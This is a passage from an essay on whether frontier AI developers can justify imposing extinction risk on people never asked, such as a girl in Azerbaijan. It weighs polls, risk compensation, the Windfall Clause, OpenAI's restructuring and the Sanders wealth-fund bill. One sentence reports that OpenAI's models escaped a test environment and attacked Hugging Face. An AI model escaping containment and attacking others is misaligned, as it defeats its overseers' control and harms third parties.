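In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June 2026, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). This suggests that the first condition was still far from being met. Some who said "likely" may not have meant it literally, and others may have thought that no politician could do anything about the risk.

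An election about AI alone would help address the complaint that nobody was asked, but mainly for the people who could vote in it. Most of the leading companies are American, so the girl in Azerbaijan could not vote in the elections that matter most.

### People who have never been asked

Asking her directly would also be difficult, because someone would first have to explain AI to her, and the explanation could change her answer. Kestin and Soares surveyed 89 people before and after an event at Harvard, lasting about an hour, where Soares gave a short talk about extinction risk and took questions. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before the event, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it.

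The attendees chose to come, and their median estimate was already around 50 percent before the talk, so they were very unlike the general public. Some may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. But if one hour can change the answers of people who already know something about AI, a developer and a critic could probably get quite different answers from a villager who knows nothing about it. To find out what she would agree to when well informed, a pollster would need to let her hear both and give her time to think.

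There is little evidence from poorer countries. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026), in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, report that half of Americans are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and that concern is lower in many of 24 other countries. We therefore can't assume that the rest of the world shares American fears. But someone who is relaxed about chatbots might still refuse a 1 percent chance of extinction, and only Americans and Australians were asked about extinction in the surveys described here. The American polls also sampled only adults or registered voters, so they excluded children.

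## Whether sharing the gains would restore the justification

If the problem with frontier AI is that the girl in Azerbaijan bears the risk and gets too little in return, the obvious remedy is to give her more. Benefit-sharing means any arrangement that passes part of the gains from AI to people who are exposed to its risks and would not otherwise receive those gains. AI companies and politicians have proposed several such arrangements. The argument that best fits the girl's case comes from the paper that introduced her as an example.

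### Paying for the risk itself

Under Bostrom and colleagues' general rule, the Risk Compensation Principle, policymakers should consider compensating people for risks of harm that other people's activities impose on them, whether or not the harm happens. This matters most when nobody could compensate them afterwards, as with extinction.

Under ordinary liability, a lorry driver who hits your fence pays for it, and the neighbours whose fences he narrowly missed get nothing. Under the Risk Compensation Principle, everyone along the road could receive a little for the chance of being hit. That would be too much trouble for fences, since the driver can pay after he hits one.

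The compensation required becomes enormous when the risk is large. Jones values a year of an average American's life at $250,000. At that rate, someone with 40 years left would lose $10 million by dying, so compensating her for a 1 percent chance of death would take $100,000. Paying that to eight billion people would take $800 trillion, about ten times the world's output in 2017. For a one-in-a-million chance, the payment would be $10 per person, or $80 billion in total, which is roughly what Anthropic raised when it listed its shares.

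Those are American figures. A poor person will usually accept a given risk for less money than a rich one, so if developers paid each person the least they would accept, the girl would get far less than an American for the same chance of death. This comes close to treating a villager's life as worth less than an investor's, which on Fahmy's view would wrong the villager even if she agreed. Paying everyone the same amount avoids the problem.

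Bostrom and colleagues also warn about incentives. Suppose a laboratory exposes its neighbours to a small risk while working on a vaccine that will help millions of people who never pay for it. If it has to pay for the risk but earns nothing from most of the benefits, it may close even though it does more good than harm. An AI company could make the same complaint, since much of the value of a new cure would go to patients. But that is a reason for governments to fund part of the compensation by taxing the people who benefit, and it doesn't justify leaving the girl out.

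### Insurance before anyone knows the winner

Another of their arguments does not depend on the danger. Nobody is sure who will build superintelligent AI, or where, and most people value an extra dollar less the richer they are. Suppose ten countries each have a one in ten chance of winning 100. If they agree beforehand to share, each gets 10 for certain. The average is the same, but the first 10 usually does a country much more good than the last 10, so all of them have a selfish reason to agree. Bostrom and colleagues make a similar point about power, since most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10 percent chance of controlling ten people's lives.

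This works like fire insurance and has the same limit, since people insure only what they might otherwise have. An eleventh country with no chance of winning would bring nothing to the pool, so the other ten would have no selfish reason to admit it. The argument might persuade the United States and China to share with each other but not with Azerbaijan. Risk compensation would include the girl again, because being exposed to the risk is enough to qualify.

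Sharing might also become very cheap. Bostrom and colleagues imagine giving everyone $40,000 a year, along with futuristic healthcare and other goods, for 5 percent of world output. The income alone would cost $304 trillion a year for the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018. For that to be 5 percent of output, the world economy would have to be about 75 times its 2017 size, or about 50 times after adjusting for price differences between countries. In 2017, 5 percent of world output would have given each person about $530.

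Growth of that size means about six doublings. Over the past century, output per person doubled roughly every 35 years. At that pace, six doublings would take 210 years. At the 10 percent yearly growth in Jones's model, they would take about 44 years, so the girl might be in her fifties when the full payments began. Bostrom and colleagues also cite the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that the economy could double every year or even every month once machines match human intelligence.

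In such a rich world, if 0.1 percent of one state's output could give everyone on Earth an excellent life, whether the winners shared at all would matter more than how much they shared. This is reassuring about the girl's standard of living but less so about fairness, because the winners would keep 95 percent or more of the output. If they could double her share while giving up little and without adding to the danger, she would still have a complaint under the proposal about fairer alternatives.

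### Who would pay, and who could make them

The best-known schemes differ a good deal in what they would do for her.

| | Who pays | Who receives | When | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause (a proposed pledge) | Companies that sign | Humanity broadly, through distributors not yet chosen | After profits pass 0.1% of world output | Depends on the contract |
| OpenAI's profit cap (2019–2025) | Investors whose returns exceed the cap | OpenAI's nonprofit | After investors reach the cap | The nonprofit and state attorneys general |
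| OpenAI Foundation's shares (since 2025) | OpenAI's other owners, who hold a smaller share | Causes the foundation chooses | Whenever the foundation spends | The foundation's board and state attorneys general |
| American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (a bill) | Large AI companies, in new shares | People in the United States | Every year, if it becomes law | The US government |

The Windfall Clause is a promise a company makes, before it has a serious prospect of extremely large profits, to give part of them away. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) justify it partly on the ground that humanity will have borne the risk of the innovations that produced the money. They suggest rates that work like an income tax, with brackets set as percentages of world output. The company would give nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent on the part between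 0.1 and 1 percent, 20 percent on the part between 1 and 10 percent, and half of anything above that.

In their example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, and owes $488 billion. That is almost a tenth of its profit, but only about $61 for each of eight billion people. At 2017 levels of output, a company would owe nothing until its yearly profit passed $81 billion. At the rate of its latest quarter, Anthropic's adjusted profit before interest and tax would be less than $8 billion a year.

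The pledge costs little to make early. O'Keefe and colleagues calculate that if a company has a 1 percent chance of such profits by 2060, and would then owe the same amount every year, the pledge costs about $650 million in present value, 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. They think American law would allow the pledge, because courts judge a decision by its expected cost at the time. They compare it with the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which looked reasonable for a company then worth $100 million and later earned him over $5 billion.

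By the same arithmetic, a company with a 30 percent chance of the windfall would give up more than $19 billion. The leading companies were much better placed to sign when they were small. None appears to have signed the Clause, although Anthropic's pledge of stock to a public benefit fund has a similar purpose and does not depend on a windfall.

It is also unclear who would sue a company that broke its promise. Each of eight billion recipients would have little reason to sue over $61, so it would help to name one recipient in advance. The Foresight Institute describes a proposed Windfall Trust that would hold the money for all of humanity and pay a basic income to the poorest people first. But *England & Wales & Windfalls* warns that differences between English and Delaware law, under which many American companies are registered, could make a Windfall Clause hard to enforce in the United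 Kingdom.

OpenAI's profit cap came closest to a working scheme for sharing the gains. Its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit would have received $900 billion from a $1 billion investment that grew to $1 trillion, but nothing from one that grew to $50 billion, because that is below the $100 billion cap.

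In October 2025, OpenAI replaced its cap on investors' returns with ordinary shares, which it says rise in proportion for every owner. The foundation's 26 percent stake is worth something even if OpenAI succeeds only modestly, but investors now keep their full share of the gains if it succeeds enormously. Enormous success is supposed to justify the gamble, so the change reduced the public's share in the futures where there would be most to distribute. The foundation's right to extra shares after 15 years makes up for some of this.

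Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026), a critical review of the restructuring, puts the foundation's stake at close to $200 billion and acknowledges that the foundation can now start spending sooner. In March, the foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. American law would require a private foundation to spend about 5 percent, or $10 billion. The foundation has also committed $25 billion to similar causes, but Fortune (2026) notes that it gave no time frame.

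Curing diseases is one of those causes, and a cheap new treatment could help the girl more than her equal share of $1 billion, which is about 12 cents. But she has no way to insist on it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can hold OpenAI to the 20 concessions they secured, but they do not answer to people in Azerbaijan. One concession requires the foundation to hold its charitable assets in California for the benefit of Californians.

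### National funds and the people outside them

The most ambitious plan is U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill introduced on 18 June 2026. It would require any company whose AI business takes in more than $200 million a year to issue new shares until the government owned half the company. A company with 100 million shares, for example, would issue another 100 million. A public fund would hold the new shares and could pay out 5 percent of its value each year.

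If the law did not lower the share price, the fund's stake in Anthropic alone would be worth $750 billion at the opening price. The fund could then pay out $37.5 billion a year, or about $110 for each person in the United States. The bill does not require the fund to sell shares to raise this money, but Anthropic's profits are much too small to cover it in dividends, so in the early years the fund would probably have to sell shares or pay out much less.

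The bill's findings state that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge and that the wealth it generates "must benefit humanity". The payments, however, would go to "every man, woman and child in the United States". If everyone in the world shared the $37.5 billion, each person would get less than $5, so Congress could not yet lift the girl out of poverty this way. But it could include her in the fund now and let her payments grow with everyone else's.

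OpenAI has also proposed a public wealth fund. The Next Web (2026) reports that AI companies would supply part of the money and that the fund would pay American citizens directly, much as Alaska's fund pays state residents from oil revenue. Alaska's payments vary a lot. According to the Sanders bill, they fell from $3,284 per person in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) says that solutions "must ultimately be global", as The Decoder points out, but it describes all these ideas as early and exploratory.

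The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) describes early talks about a more immediate transfer. Moon (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants other leading AI companies to give the US government 5 percent as well. Not For Private Gain worries that OpenAI might take its 5 percent out of the foundation's holding. In that case, one government would receive money meant for humanity.

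None of this had become law by late August. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes that companies might challenge the Sanders bill as unconstitutional and that no details of the White House discussions were public as of July.

Other countries can invest for their own citizens. Fortune (2026) lists Canada, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Saudi Arabia among those planning AI-focused wealth funds. Azerbaijan has a state oil fund, which could buy shares in AI companies on the girl's behalf. This might be a sensible investment, but it would not compensate her for bearing the risk, because her country would pay the market price for the shares.

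Taxes have a similar limitation. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxing windfall profits may be better overall than relying on a private pledge, since elected governments would decide how to spend the money. But governments spend most tax revenue at home, whereas pledged money can go abroad without waiting for a political majority. *Democratising AI* (2023) also gives the gap between leading and lagging nations as one reason to distribute AI profits more widely. Most of the schemes that states could best enforce would therefore pay nothing to someone outside the leading countries.

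### Viruses, dangerous research and a cooler planet

International benefit-sharing exists in public health. In 2007, Indonesia, which had one of the world's worst outbreaks of bird flu, stopped sending virus samples to the World Health Organization (WHO). Countries had long supplied such samples freely, and companies used them to make vaccines. Indonesia protested after learning that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, because it expected richer countries to buy up the supply.

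Under rules that the WHO's members agreed on in 2011, a vaccine maker that wants samples of potentially pandemic influenza viruses signs a contract with the WHO and chooses from a list of commitments, such as donating at least 10 percent of the vaccine it makes during a pandemic. Companies that use the WHO's laboratory network also pay half of its running costs every year. The Pandemic Agreement of 2025, which the United States did not join, extends the approach to other diseases and aims for 20 percent of production, at least half of it free.

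These rules answer several doubts about benefit-sharing. Companies accept them before anyone knows who will profit, they sign a contract that someone can enforce, and they make part of the payment in advance. But Indonesia won better terms because it could withhold something the companies needed, and the girl has nothing that an AI company needs. Perhaps a large group of countries could get similar terms by threatening to close their markets to companies that refuse to share.

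Indonesia's complaint was also partly about its contribution, since the vaccine came from its virus. The nearest parallel in AI is the claim of people whose writing and art were used to train the models, and the Sanders bill relies on that claim. A villager who has never posted anything online can't make that claim, but she faces the same risk of extinction.

Gain-of-function research is closer to her case. Scientists sometimes make a virus more dangerous to study how a pandemic might start, and an escaped virus could kill people who had never heard of the laboratory. Michael Selgelid's *Gain-of-Function Research: Ethical Analysis* (2016), commissioned by the US National Institutes of Health, lists a fair distribution of risks and benefits as one of several principles, along with keeping the risks as low as possible. Selgelid regards acceptability as a matter of degree. On this approach,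 sharing the vaccines would make the research easier to justify but would not excuse poor containment. The US government paused funding for some of this research from 2014 to 2017 while it worked out how to review the risks.

Solar geoengineering raises the problem of consent most directly. One country could cool the whole planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, and this might change the rainfall that farmers elsewhere depend on. Pak-Hang Wong's *Consenting to Geoengineering* (2016) distinguishes explicit, implied and hypothetical consent, and examines how each could apply. Requiring explicit consent from everyone would again give each person a veto. Implied consent is agreement we infer from what people do, such as rolling up a sleeve for an injection.

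Accepting a share of the gains does not imply consent to the risk if refusing the money would not stop the project. Rolling up a sleeve for a nurse counts as agreement because the nurse would stop if the patient pulled it down again. A farmer who cashes a compensation cheque for geoengineering would get the same weather if he tore it up. Cashing it shows only that he prefers the weather and the money to the weather alone, so compensation can help only with hypothetical consent.

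### A promise that pays only after success

Apart from the foundation's current spending, most of the money in these schemes arrives only if AI goes well. A developer can reply that the schemes still improve the girl's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, just as an insurance policy has value even though most policyholders never claim. That reply is fair up to a point, because the individual test already weighs her gains by the chance of success.

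But AI could also fail to produce a windfall without killing anyone. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of extinction, a 50 percent chance of a windfall, and a 40 percent chance that AI companies never earn enough to trigger a payment. A promise of $1,000 from the windfall is then worth $500 in expectation. If there is no windfall, the girl will have run the risk and received nothing, and the same could happen after a smaller catastrophe that bankrupted the companies. A promise that depends on profits therefore pays her too little, because she bears the risk whether or not the companies make money.

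The winners may not keep their promises to share the gains. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that careful drafting can close loopholes but probably cannot stop a company that deliberately ignores its obligations. A commenter on *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* doubts that law would matter much after superintelligence, since governments might be relevant only if the AI was designed to care about them. OpenAI lawfully removed its cap within about six years, before it had a windfall to share.

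One reply is that the developer could hand over shares now, so that the girl does not have to rely on its later generosity. Shares would protect her if the company changed its mind, but not if it were powerful enough to ignore its shareholders. Another reply is that a promise can be valuable without being certain. In the discounted life-expectancy calculation, a person needs about a 14 percent chance of access to justify a 10 percent risk of extinction. If a developer promises treatment for everyone and the girl thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it will keep the promise, that is enough to justify the risk. If the risk of extinction is 20 percent, she needs about a 32 percent chance of access, so the same promise would not be enough.

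### Money without a say

Critics can also object that receiving a share of the money doesn't give people a say in the decision. The Windfall Clause gives recipients no influence over what a company builds. But under the Sanders bill, seven commissioners barred from owning shares in AI companies would vote the fund's stock and choose directors, who could put public safety ahead of profit. To some extent, this would give people without a personal stake the power to stop a founder. However, the president would appoint the commissioners with the Senate's approval, so foreigners would have no more say than before.

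The OpenAI Foundation already has both money and control. It appoints the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model. According to Not For Private Gain, the committee's chair testified that the committee had formally requested two delays and met no resistance. But nearly all the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and there is no public sign that the committee has its own staff. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. It is not publicly known whether the committee had heard about the earlier warning signs.

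A public stake might even make decisions worse. A government that owns half of every AI company could lose billions of dollars by pausing development, and its voters may come to count on the yearly payment. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that AI companies may be looking for insurance against regulation. If so, a transfer that improves the terms for Americans could weaken the regulator that is supposed to protect everyone else. A fund that held no AI shares and was funded by a fixed tax would reduce this problem but not remove it, because the tax would bring in more when the companies did well.

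Even under a generous scheme with wise commissioners, paying people for a risk would not mean that they had agreed to it. When a government takes a family's land for a railway and pays a fair price, the family may have no complaint about the price, but nobody says that it consented to the sale. The Risk Compensation Principle is a rule about what exposed people should get, and it does not claim that payment amounts to consent. Defenders of forced purchase usually justify it by a public need for the railway and a lawful procedure as well as the payment. A developer who pays the girl would similarly have to show that the risk was necessary and that somebody with the authority to impose it had approved it.

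### Paying in advance

Many of these difficulties would shrink if developers paid before they took the risk. The girl would have the money even if AI failed commercially or a company broke its promises. If a catastrophe came ten years later, she would at least have had ten years to use the money.

Developers can share the gains before they make a profit, because investors already pay for the earnings they expect. A trust that owned some of a developer's shares could sell a few each year and give the proceeds to people in Azerbaijan.

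Sharing the gains would make up for only a very small risk. Even if Anthropic were divided equally, each person's $190 would make up for only about a 1 in 50,000 chance of losing 40 years of life, at Jones's American valuation. If the girl valued a year of her life at $5,000, the same sum would make up for about a 1 in 1,000 chance, but only because she is poor. Both figures are far below 10 percent, or even 1 percent. Outweighing a risk that large would take something like a much longer life, which nobody can provide before the technology exists.

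Money paid in advance would do more if it were spent on making sure later benefits reach her. A village with a clinic has a better chance of getting a new medicine than one where each person has received $190. The winners would also find it hard to take the clinic back, and it would be useful even if AI never produced a cure.

Charging in advance could also reduce the danger. If a company had to pay everyone $10 for each one-in-a-million chance of extinction, halving the risk of a training run from two in a million to one in a million would save it $80 billion. Under the Windfall Clause, a careful company and a reckless one with the same profits owe the same amount. But the company would have a strong motive to underestimate the risk, so someone independent would have to estimate it.

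A developer offering an advance payment could also explain the risk and count how many people wanted to accept. Their answers would be better evidence of what exposed people would agree to than any existing poll, provided that those in desperate need of cash did not feel compelled to say yes. But the answers would amount to actual consent only if the developer was prepared to stop when people refused. If the training run would go ahead anyway, sending the money back would leave the girl poorer without reducing her risk.
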